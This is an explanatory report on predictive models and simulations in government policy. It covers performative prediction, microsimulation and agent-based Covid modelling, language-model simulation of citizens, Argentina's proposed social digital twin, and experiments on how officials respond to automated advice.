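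The comparison with officials is a weaker answer to the objection about intervention. A school counsellor can ask why a student has stopped attending and learn about the move. A counsellor with a risk score can also ask, so the objection is strongest where the decision rests on the score alone, without a conversation with the student.

As an alternative to both, an agency can hold a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard, or use broad categories, as American states did when they offered early Covid-19 vaccines by age and occupation. People could understand those categories and argue about them. Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they wrote instead that it fails "on its own terms", but they still put the burden of proof on developers. That seems reasonable for a government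 system that people cannot opt out of, as long as developers have to show that the system is better than current practice, not that it is perfect.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Another problem is that acting on a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because its model predicts default. The higher payments then make default more likely. Acting on a forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. If a police force sends patrols to an area where it expects burglaries, the patrols may deter them, and the forecast will look wrong even though it helped prevent the burglaries.

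Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results once people act on a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its performative risk is its average error on the world it helps to create:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible value of PR. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, so retraining it on those data would not change it. A numerical version of an example in the paper shows that the two can differ.

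Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank used no model, and every 10 points by which the predicted risk exceeds 50% adds 2 points to the real risk. In a second group, the mirror image of the first, 30% would default without a model, and predictions below 50% lower the real risk at the same rate. For the first group, a model fitted to the old data predicts 70%, and the default rate rises to 74%. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75%. But the model with the lowest average squared error across both groups predicts 83% for the first group and pushes its default rate up to about 77%. This model overstates the risk but has a lower average error because outcomes are easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50%.

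In this example, minimising error means causing more people to default. Even the stable model, which looks perfectly accurate, has raised the default rate by 5 points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from them. A back-test that compares predictions with outcomes would not reveal the harm.

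Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly curved and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in people's behaviour. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that algorithms with low regret reach stability without those conditions, though a stable model is not necessarily a good one. An algorithm has low regret if it does almost as well over time as the best fixed model in hindsight.

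An epidemic forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In a simplified case from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections exceeds 50%, and distancing keeps infections low. If the forecast is 50% or less, the government does nothing and infections soar, so no single forecast probability can be accurate.

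The solution is to publish two forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. Both can be correct whatever the government decides. This works only if the forecasts affect infections solely through the government's decision. If they frighten people into staying home before any order, publishing them can again make them wrong. And since the government can choose only one policy, nobody can observe whether the forecast for the other was right.

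### Better predictions or more places

An agency with money to spend on a support programme could improve its model or help more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with the prediction-access ratio:

PAR = gain from a small increase in capacity / gain from a small improvement in prediction

The agency should expand capacity when that increase costs less than PAR times as much as the improvement in prediction. If PAR is 3, for instance, it should expand capacity as long as the increase costs less than three times as much as the improvement.

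In the simplest case, people's benefit from the programme follows a bell curve and the agency can serve only a small share of them, α. If γ is the square root of the share of that variation that the model explains, PAR is roughly γ/α. For example, if the agency can serve 2% of people and the model explains 16% of the variation, γ is 0.4 and the ratio is about 20. The theorem gives the ratio only to within a factor of four, so it could be as low as 5, but that would still be a strong case for more places. A better model only improves the choice of who fills the existing places, whereas each new place helps someone who would have gone without.

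Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask the same question about an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need. They proved that, for small and equal steps, capacity is worth at least as much as prediction under these conditions:

- the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in need
- the worst-off group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population
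- the agency can screen no more people than there are in that group.

Better prediction is most valuable when the current model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and capacity matches the size of the group. An agency with no model may therefore gain a lot from a basic one.

They checked this against the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, and the model explained 15% of the variation in spell length. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three quarters of them, the employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper did slightly worse than the full model, and screening modestly more jobseekers would make up the difference.

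These results do not justify investigating more people for fraud. Perdomo limits the argument to goods that mostly help those who receive them, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm. Both arguments also require the agency to know its costs. Perdomo's model further assumes that the programme's effect on each person can be predicted, an ability that Wang and colleagues say is usually missing.

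*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) shows that this advice depends on how success is measured. The paper uses survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that pays $100 to households that a model identifies as poor. Collecting the data to score one household costs $13. When success was measured by the number of poor households reached, paying more households did far more good than collecting data on more households, but it also cost about eight times as much per household. A typical programme, with data on 20% of households and payments to 5%, already had about the right balance between the two. Under a standard measure that gives more weight to money the poorer the recipient is, the same programme, with the same households and model, should have spent more on data and paid fewer households.

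Agencies may not need individual predictions if they can target whole neighbourhoods or schools. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on a theoretical result by Shirali and colleagues that targeting individuals works better only when inequality between these units is low and the budget is high. This doesn't always hold in practice. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research on eviction prevention in which contacting individuals at risk worked substantially better than targeting neighbourhoods.

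Agencies can also spend money on checking predictions. Even a perfect risk score leaves uncertainty about individuals, because people with identical records can have different needs. In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) proved that an agency handing out a limited benefit should give it directly to people with the highest scores and save its checks for those near the cutoff.

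Suppose an agency has 100 grants and can make 40 home visits. Eighty applicants each have a 95% chance of being in need, 40 have a 50% chance, and the rest have a 5% chance. Without visits, the agency would fund the top 80 and 20 from the middle group, and reach about 86 people in need. If it visited 40 of the top group, it would reach about 87. Visiting the middle group instead would raise the figure to about 96, because the agency could give the last 20 grants only to people whose need it had confirmed. The calculation assumes that a visit always reveals whether the applicant is in need and places no burden on them.

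## Policy simulations tested against what happened

Forecasts from policy simulations are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy the government did not choose. But a forecast often includes a number that officials can count later, such as how many households lose money, and in a few cases researchers have compared the forecast with the actual count.

### Applying new rules to a sample of households

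Tax and benefit microsimulation is the standard way to estimate the cost of a change in benefits. Analysts start with a survey of real households. They run each household through a coded version of today's rules and then through the proposed rules. Each household has a weight, which is the number of households in the country that it stands for. The analysts multiply each household's gain or loss by its weight and add up the results:

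cost of reform = Σ weight × (new benefit − old benefit)

Suppose the state pays a household £120 a week towards its rent and withdraws 60p for every pound the household earns above £100. A minister wants to withdraw only 40p. The survey in this invented example contains three households.

| Household | Households it stands for | Weekly earnings | Benefit now | Benefit after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
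| A | 1,000 | £0 | £120 | £120 |
| B | 3,000 | £200 | £60 | £80 |
| C | 2,000 | £350 | £0 | £20 |

The benefit now costs £300,000 a week (1,000 × £120 plus 3,000 × £60). The reform would raise this to £400,000, an extra £100,000 a week.

That estimate is calculated correctly, but it assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. Household B would now keep 60p of each extra pound it earns instead of 40p, so it might take another shift. If that raises its earnings to £250, its benefit falls back to £60 and the cost of the reform drops to £40,000. Household C, which used to get no benefit, might work less, because the state would now make up £40 of every £100 it stopped earning. If C drops a day's work and earns £250 while B changes nothing, the reform costs £180,000.

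Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption to see how far the answer moves. If e is the extra amount that each type B household earns per week, and the other households stay as they are, the cost of the reform is:

£100,000 − £1,200 × e

The reform would pay for itself if e reached about £83. If economists thought that e was between £0 and £30, the analysts could report an uncertainty range of £64,000 to £100,000 instead of a single figure. This range would still be too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty about e. For instance, some people never claim what they are owed, and if half of the type C households didn't claim their £20, the cost would fall by another £20,000. The survey may also include very few households of the type a reform affects.

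In April 2013, the British government began cutting housing benefit for working-age tenants of social housing who had a spare bedroom. The Department for Work and Pensions (2012), in *Housing Benefit: Size Criteria for People Renting in the Social Rented Sector*, had used survey data to estimate that the cut would affect 660,000 claimants, who would lose an average of £14 a week. The department's records showed about 523,000 affected claimants in August 2013, 21% fewer than estimated, but the average loss was close to the estimate.

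Tenants who moved to avoid the cut explain only a small part of the gap. The estimate was too high by 137,000, while the department's interim evaluation, *Evaluation of Removal of the Spare Room Subsidy* (2014), found that 4.5% of affected claimants, roughly 25,000 people, had moved to a smaller social home in the first six months. Others may have found work, some landlords reclassified rooms, and the survey data were a few years old by the time the cut began. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered. One comparison can't show how accurate microsimulation usually is, but in this case the model predicted the loss per household much better than the number of households.

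### Agents who affect each other

The households in a microsimulation do not interact. This works for estimating the cost of a benefit, but not for modelling an epidemic, where what happens to one person depends on what others do. An agent-based model simulates these interactions by giving each simulated person (an agent) characteristics and rules of behaviour. The computer places the agents in homes, schools and workplaces and moves time forward in small steps. At each step, agents come into contact, and some infect others with a probability the modellers have set. The modellers repeat the simulation with different random draws, because one chance infection early on can change the result. To test a policy, they change a rule, for example by closing the schools, and compare the two sets of runs.

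Britain's government relied partly on a model of this kind at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. It estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if neither the government nor the public did anything. A national lockdown began a week later, so nobody can check that figure against what happened. The lower actual death toll does not prove that the model was wrong, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

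A fairer test is to back-test the model by giving it only the information available at some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) did much of this in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, rerunning Imperial's code with data from March 2020 and the policies that Britain went on to adopt. They found that it would have forecast the first wave well with a reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune) of about 3.5. Imperial's main assumption was 2.4, and it had tested values from 2.0 to 2.6.

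The difference matters a lot because infections multiply. One case leads to about 80 new cases in the fifth round of infection, after about a month, if each infected person infects 2.4 others on average, and to about 525 if each infects 3.5. Imperial published a range for this number, but the best-fitting value lies well outside it. Even a minister who took the range into account would have expected the epidemic to grow more slowly than it did.

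The result partly supports the model, since changing one input was enough to bring it close to the data. But Rice and colleagues could identify that input only because they knew how the epidemic had gone, and a model with many adjustable inputs can be made to fit many different curves. In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) counted 940 inputs in Imperial's model. The output was most sensitive to 19 of them, and the model magnified uncertainty about these inputs by up to 300%. A forecast from a single set of inputs therefore provides little information, and modellers who want a realistic range have to vary the sensitive inputs together.

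Rice and colleagues also found that the model predicted more total deaths if schools closed and younger people isolated, because these measures would postpone infections to later waves. Few people expected this result, which depended on having no effective vaccine. Vaccination began in Britain that December, making it far more valuable to postpone infections than it was in the model.

NHS Test and Trace, which ran Covid testing in England, used epidemiological modelling to plan its staff and testing capacity. According to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022), it underestimated demand in September 2020. As a result, people waited longer for results, and some could not get a test.

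### Asking a language model to answer for people

In a microsimulation or an agent-based model, researchers have to specify how people will behave. The newest method uses a language model to simulate their behaviour instead. A researcher gives the model a description of a person, based on survey answers or an interview, and prompts it to answer as that person would. The researcher repeats this for a sample that resembles the population, then weights the answers and adds them up as in a microsimulation. To test a policy, the researcher describes it to half of the simulated people and compares their answers with the other half's.

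Policy simulations are inexpensive to run and can be tried on policies that have no precedent. How good their answers are depends on what a ministry wants to know, and the results of tests so far differ considerably.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model to simulate each person. The simulations matched participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. But Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, compared Americans with their simulated versions across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, and found an average correlation between the two of only about 0.2.

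Part of the explanation may be that the two figures measure different things. Suppose 80 out of 100 people support a policy. A model that answers "yes" for everybody is right 80 times, but it can't tell supporters from opponents. Correlation measures the ability to tell them apart. A ministry that only wants to know how many people support the policy might not need this, but Peng and colleagues also found that giving the model rich data about each person did not substantially improve its estimates of the population average. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones. They were also more accurate for people who were better educated, richer and politically moderate, which is a problem for a ministry whose policies mostly affect poor people.

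Models seem to do better at predicting which of several messages or policies has the larger effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used a model to simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished, so the model had not simply memorised the results. Even a perfect correlation would not make the predicted sizes right. If three policies raise employment by 1, 2 and 3 points, a model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 ranks them perfectly but doubles every benefit. Survey experiments also record what people say, which may differ from what they do when a policy affects their own rent.

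Field experiments come closer to what a ministry needs because they measure behaviour. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested predictions for 319 field experiments from the economics literature and reported 78% accuracy. Performance was very uneven, with weak spots related to gender, ethnicity and social norms. Published experiments may also appear in a model's training data, which would inflate the score.

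A smaller comparison from Peru suggests what the simulations miss. El Comercio's *Gemelos, pero no iguales* describes how two firms, Datum and Wortya, used three language models to imitate three types of Peruvian family, then interviewed both the real families and the imitations. Their answers were very similar when they were asked which expenses to protect in an economic crisis. They differed on the future, where the real families were cautious and kept returning to their present worries, while the imitations' answers calmly covered good and bad scenarios. The column gives no figures, so this is weak evidence, but a ministry considering a sudden benefit cut should still find out whether its simulated families react with the alarm that real families might.

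All of these tests used models that are now at least a year old, and current ones may do better. Researchers could test this by publishing the models' predictions for a policy trial before it starts, and comparing them with a simple alternative such as the average effect of similar past policies.

### A railway contract and the Aqua Book

Much of Britain's detailed official guidance on checking government models came about because of a failed railway contract. In 2012 the Department for Transport held a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line, which links London and Glasgow. The department had to work out how much money each bidder's owners should put at risk in case the business did badly. According to the *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), the official investigation, staff did this with a tool designed for another purpose, which produced figures adjusted to remove inflation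 when the department needed figures that included it.

The mistake is easy to make and can be very large. At 3% annual inflation, £100 million in today's prices is about £156 million in the prices of 15 years from now. This and other problems led to bidders receiving incorrect information, and the government cancelled the competition that October.

The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to examine how departments checked all their models. His report, HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), found that hundreds of models influenced policy and that departments checked them in widely different ways. It made eight recommendations. Every "business critical" model should have checks suited to the risks of using it, and one named senior person should be responsible for it throughout its life. When officials send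 results to a minister, they should say what checks they did and confirm that users understand the model's limits. If there was no time for proper checks, they should say so.

Some of the experts the review consulted believed that an organisation's expectations of quality shaped behaviour more than detailed procedures did. Several people also wanted analysts to be able to say no, for example when someone relied on a result more than the model justified. The review did not judge individual models, so it is not evidence of their accuracy.

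A cross-government group turned these ideas into the Aqua Book, whose first edition came out in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), uses "shall" for what is mandatory and "should" for what departments must either do or explain not doing. The mandatory rules include these:

- All analysis shall be assured, which means that somebody checks it is fit for its purpose.
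- The analyst and the person formally responsible for checking the work shall be different people, even on a quick job.
- All analysis shall have user documentation, even if the only user is the analyst who did it.
- The project shall leave a traceable record of the checks.

Models should be checked more thoroughly the more complex they are and the more damage an error could do. The book recommends a log of assumptions that records who made each one, why, and how much it affects the result. In the three-household example, the log would show that somebody had set B's extra earnings at zero, and that this changed the result by up to £60,000 a week if B would really have earned £50 more.

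The book distinguishes verification, which checks that a model works as designed, from validation, which checks that it suits the task it is being used for. Good verification should catch a mix-up between real and inflated prices. Borrowing a tool from another task, as the transport staff did, is a validation problem even if the tool has no bugs. The book lists reuse of existing work among the factors that affect how much checking a project needs.

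For AI and other black-box models, the book puts more weight on having subject experts validate the outputs. It also describes the usual practice of testing a model on data that its builders held back, which is necessary but not sufficient for a policy simulation. If the builders hold back a random tenth of last year's households, the test shows how well the model describes other households under last year's rules, but not how households will behave under new ones. A better test would use data from before an earlier reform to predict what happened after it.

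A department can follow all of these rules and still make a wrong forecast. Imperial's main problem in March 2020 was that nobody knew how fast the virus spread, and having a second analyst check the code would not have fixed that. The rules can remove avoidable errors and make the rest harder to hide. When the Department for Education made a mistake in schools' funding allocations for 2024–25, it commissioned and published an independent review of how the mistake got past its checks. The Government Analysis Function cites this as an example of openness.

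### What a digital twin adds

A digital twin is a simulation that constantly receives data from the thing it represents and updates itself to match, as Los Andes' *Gemelos Digitales* explains, while an ordinary simulation runs on a fixed set of data. Engineers use twins of engines and turbines to spot failing parts before they break, and cities use digital twins for traffic and energy.

A society is harder to simulate and test than a turbine. Engineers know a turbine's physics, can put sensors on the parts that matter, and can run it at two speeds to see what changes. The workings of a society are less well understood, and they are harder to measure and experiment on.

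Many of the things that determine how a family responds to a policy are not in any government database. The state may know a woman's wages, but it probably doesn't know that her mother looks after the children on Tuesdays. If her mother falls ill, the woman may leave her job, which wage data would not have predicted.

People also change their behaviour in response to policy. Earlier examples showed how a forecast can change its own outcome. The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about policy models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), now called the Lucas critique. Patterns in past data reflect how people behaved under past rules, so they may not hold when the rules change. Suppose a benefit stops when a household earns £300 a week, and the data show that very few households earn between £300 and £350. A ministry might conclude that raising the limit to £350 would cost almost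 nothing. But households may be keeping their earnings below £300 to avoid losing the benefit. If the limit rose, many of them could raise their earnings towards £350.

No one can observe the same country in the same year under two different policies. Governments can partly get around this by introducing a reform first in randomly chosen places and comparing them with the others. This is slow and often unpopular, and it may miss effects that appear only when the whole country changes, such as rising rents. A ministry can still learn much more about cause and effect this way than from a larger database.

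Live data does not directly help with any of these problems. It gives a more current picture, which is useful if, for example, unemployment jumps in one province. *Gemelos digitales* (2026), an opinion article in Infobae, makes a similar point about Virtual Singapore, a digital twin of the city that combines maps with traffic, population and climate data. It says the twin works well for planning construction or an emergency response but failed in the pandemic because people's behaviour no longer resembled anything in its records. The article gives no figures for this failure, but its reasoning is sound.

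### Argentina's Gemelo Digital Social

On 22 May 2026, Argentina's Ministry of Human Capital, which runs the country's social programmes, announced a digital twin for social policy called the Gemelo Digital Social. President Javier Milei shared a video that presented it as the first system to help predict the future. Ámbito's *Capital Humano anunció el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial para políticas públicas* reported that the system would describe what is happening, explain why, predict what could happen, and prescribe what the government should do.

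Some of these promises are much harder to keep than others. Describing a population mostly requires good records, and anyone could check the result against a census. Explaining requires evidence about causes, usually from a trial or a historical accident in which similar people were treated differently. Researchers could test predictions against the results of an earlier reform. Before a computer can prescribe the "best" policy, someone has to decide what counts as better, which is a job for politicians. A twin that maximises employment would produce different recommendations from one that minimises child poverty.

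The ministry also called the project the first application of digital twins to social policy anywhere. It may be the first to use that label, but governments have simulated changes to taxes and benefits for decades, and Macpherson's review listed a British model that did so in 2013. The constant flow of data would be new, as would using the simulation to recommend policies as well as estimate their effects.

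The ministry gave two different accounts of what data the project would use. In a statement on 27 May, it said that the project was at a preliminary stage, that ministry staff would develop it, and that it would use anonymised data and no personal data. In a longer text circulated at the same time, the ministry referred to large volumes of information from across the state and the private sector, and said that more integrated data would make the model more powerful. Two members of Congress, Rossi and García (2026), reproduced both accounts in a motion to summon the minister, Sandra Pettovello. They argued that the project was either a mass integration of personal data or a limited statistical model, and could not be both.

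To find out whether job training helps people leave a benefit, the ministry would have to link each person's training record to their benefit record before it could delete the names. The finished model might contain no personal data, but building it would use a great deal. Much of what the ministry wanted may not need linked records, because a microsimulation can run on an anonymous survey of a few thousand households.

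The plan left discussion of privacy, ethics and the law to the last of its four phases, after the ministry had chosen its technology and settled how departments would share data. Infobae called this order backwards, arguing that nobody can build a reliable model without knowing which data it may lawfully use. Rossi and García also asked the minister to explain the order.

Members of Congress also asked about control. In a request for information published by the lower house, Agustín Rossi asked how humans would intervene in the system's decisions and whether anyone outside the ministry would audit it (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2026). He also asked whether it would remove people from benefits automatically, profile them or score them. In another request, María Teresa García asked which decisions the ministry would delegate to AI (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2026). In a joint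 motion, they asked whether an official would have to intervene before any decision that affected a claimant's rights, and whether outsiders could inspect the source code.

The answers matter because the ministry's promise of anonymised data and the fear of automatic benefit cuts concern two different kinds of software. A model that really contains no personal data can't stop Maria's payments, because it can't identify her. A model that scores individual claimants could, and it would need the safeguards that apply to any decision about a person. The requests are evidence of legislators' concerns, but they don't show that the ministry planned either kind of software.

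On 2 August, more than two months after the announcement, Celichini reported in *Gemelo Social Digital* (2026), published in the newspaper La Nación, that people in the ministry admitted "there is nothing". On 31 August, AIthropology Lab wrote in *Palantir y el gemelo que todavía no existe* (2026) that the government had acknowledged the twin had not reached the design stage. On 28 August, more than thirty specialists and campaigners had met in the lower house to discuss the role of the American data company Palantir in Argentina, but the government officials who were invited did not come. Some commentators had linked Palantir to the twin, although the official announcements did not mention the company.

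No system exists, so there are no forecasts to test, and the case provides no evidence about whether a social digital twin would work. It does show that a government can promise one, and set off a national argument about it, before designing anything. The ministry does have another platform, SISOC, which holds information on the people and families in several social programmes. According to an April 2026 ministry statement cited in García's request, SISOC already uses AI to read documents, detect unusual patterns and send automatic alerts about possible inconsistencies.

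## Experiments with officials who receive automated advice

Rossi and García asked whether an official would have to step in before Argentina's digital twin affected anyone's rights. This is a common safeguard, but it works only if officials notice when a model is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people notice by giving them automated advice, some of it bad, and recording what they decide.

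### When following advice is a mistake

Automation bias means accepting automated advice without enough checking. It is clearest when other evidence contradicts the advice. Suppose a model flags Maria's rent claim as an overpayment, but the payslips in her file show that the amount is right. An official who cuts her benefit anyway shows automation bias. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a broader term, overreliance, which also covers handing over decisions that a person ought to make.

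Justified reliance on a model can look the same as bias. If a model is right in 95% of cases and an official working alone would be right in 85%, the official should usually follow the model when nothing in the file contradicts it. Even if the official then accepts all of the model's errors, they will be wrong in 5% of cases instead of 15%. To judge whether an official is biased, we therefore need to know both how many errors the official accepted and whether the file contained information that could have revealed them.

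Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype. An official might accept a high fraud score for a claimant with a foreign name but double-check the same score for other claimants. This official may look like a careful reviewer because they override the model fairly often, but claimants with foreign names don't benefit from those checks.

### Dutch decisions about teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both biases in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers, using a prediction of how well each would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

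The first experiment, with 605 participants, and the second, with 904, found no evidence of automation bias, since people did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert. This comparison is a good way to isolate what is special about algorithms, but it can't rule out that people trusted both sources too much, because it would also have found no automation bias if both groups had ignored the contrary evidence equally often.

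The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference, so the bias seems to come from how people use advice of any kind. A school that replaced its expert with a neutral algorithm could still treat minority teachers worse.

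The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results.

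That explanation is plausible, but the third experiment changed both the participants and the timing. Civil servants may always be more careful than the public, or more practised at recognising a survey question about discrimination. Repeating the experiment with civil servants now, years after the scandal, would help to tell these explanations apart, because an effect caused by the scandal may have worn off.

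### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking would correct a model that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). These professionals choose between applicants on limited information, as many officials do, but they are not officials themselves.

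The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes, then received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train "fair" models, which ignored gender and nationality, and "generic" models, which used both. The generic models favoured men strongly and, to a somewhat lesser extent, Germans.

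Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the discriminatory one. The researchers told those with a model which kind they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

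Neither model persuaded people much. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, which was its strongest recommendation, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Tossing a coin would have given 50%. The rate was about the same for the fair and the discriminatory model, although the researchers had expected people to follow the fair one more. (In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues describe 55% as the share of all advice that people followed, but the full report gives it only for the strongest recommendations.)

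Ignoring the models cost the participants money, as the average results of their chosen applicants show.

| | Banking: points repaid | Hiring: sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair model | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the discriminatory model | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Following the fair model every time | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Following the discriminatory model every time | 119.8 | 64.8 |

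Professionals working alone did no better than chance, and advice from a model barely changed that. The models would probably do worse with new applicants, because the researchers trained them on the same applicants used in the experiment and kept no separate test set. Still, within the experiment, people disregarded advice that was better than their own judgement.

Professionals who used the discriminatory model also absorbed some of its bias and chose Italians less often than those who worked alone. The effect on women is less clear. Participants slightly favoured women when they had no model, but not when they used the fair one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), the conference paper on the experiment, reports that the discriminatory model turned this preference into a bias against women. The detailed results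 in the full report instead show a smaller preference for women, with a clear reversal only among male participants.

The conference paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a model's advice, and that they followed the discriminatory model more often when its advice matched their preferences. The second finding may simply reflect the preferences participants already had, rather than selective adherence. Suppose a banker picks the German applicant 60% of the time without advice, and a recommendation for either applicant makes the banker five percentage points more likely to pick that applicant. The banker will then follow the model 65% of the time when it recommends the German and 45% of the time when it recommends the Italian, even though both recommendations have the same effect. The data fit this explanation fairly well, because participants' own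 preferences affected their choices about equally with and without a model.

Participants judged the discriminatory model to be as fair as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them what it did. Those who said they relied on the model were no more likely to follow it than those who said they didn't.

The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Several put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and one said that a bank "is there to make money, not to help people". An official who thinks like this may recognise that a recommendation is discriminatory and still approve it, and better training in spotting bias would not prevent that. Interviewees also wanted guidance on when to override a model, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are,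 but the complaint about feedback is plausible, because people can't learn to recognise a model's mistakes if they never hear about them.

### Advice from language models

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models' fluent prose makes their advice more credible, and that the advice is harder to check for people who have no procedure of their own for the subject. The paper also cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip checks when they are under mental strain, as a caseworker with a full waiting room would be.

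Fluent advice can also make caseworkers much more accurate. In a randomised experiment in Los Angeles, caseworkers from nonprofits answered difficult multiple-choice questions about their work, drawn from a set of 770. Those without help got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestions, which the researchers had altered so that between 53% and 100% were correct. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which covers a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in the city, reports an average improvement in accuracy of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. A relative gain of that size would raise accuracy from 49% to about 69%.

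Even the worst chatbot in the experiment was right slightly more often than the average unaided caseworker, so a caseworker who copied all its answers would on average have given clients better information. By most definitions, that caseworker would also have been relying on it too much, and would have given wrong answers to some questions they could have answered correctly alone. In the pilot, caseworkers used the chatbot less as time went on, and it could not improve the answers they gave without it.

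In an experiment on hiring, people followed biased advice much more readily than the Italian and German professionals did. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how researchers at the University of Washington asked participants to pick three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as names signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias, which they based on their earlier study of three common AI systems. With no AI, or a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time.

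The gap between 55% and 90% is probably due more to differences between the tasks than between the participants. The Washington candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no obvious reason to reject the AI's favourites. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, income, education and interview score, and they had just stated which of these they cared about. If this explanation is right, a biased model has the most influence in close cases. An agency that gives officials only the cases too close for a rule to settle may therefore be giving them the cases in which they will defer to the model.

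### When review adds errors

A reviewer can make a model's decisions worse without being biased or careless. Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 30% of those errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 150 of them but introduces 190 new errors among the 9,500 correct decisions. The total rises from 500 to 540, which raises the error rate from 5% to 5.4%.

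Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if ec > (1 − e)w, which can also be written as:

c / w > (1 − e) / e

With a model that errs in 5% of cases, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer helps only if they are more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. The reviewer in the example is only 15 times as likely, and so does not help with this model, but would help with one that errs more often.

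| Model's error rate | Ratio of c to w needed | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 8.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.4% |
| 2% | 49 | 3.4% |

This reviewer stops being useful once the model's error rate falls below 6.25%. An agency that improves its model should therefore test its reviewers again, because they may now be adding more errors than they remove.

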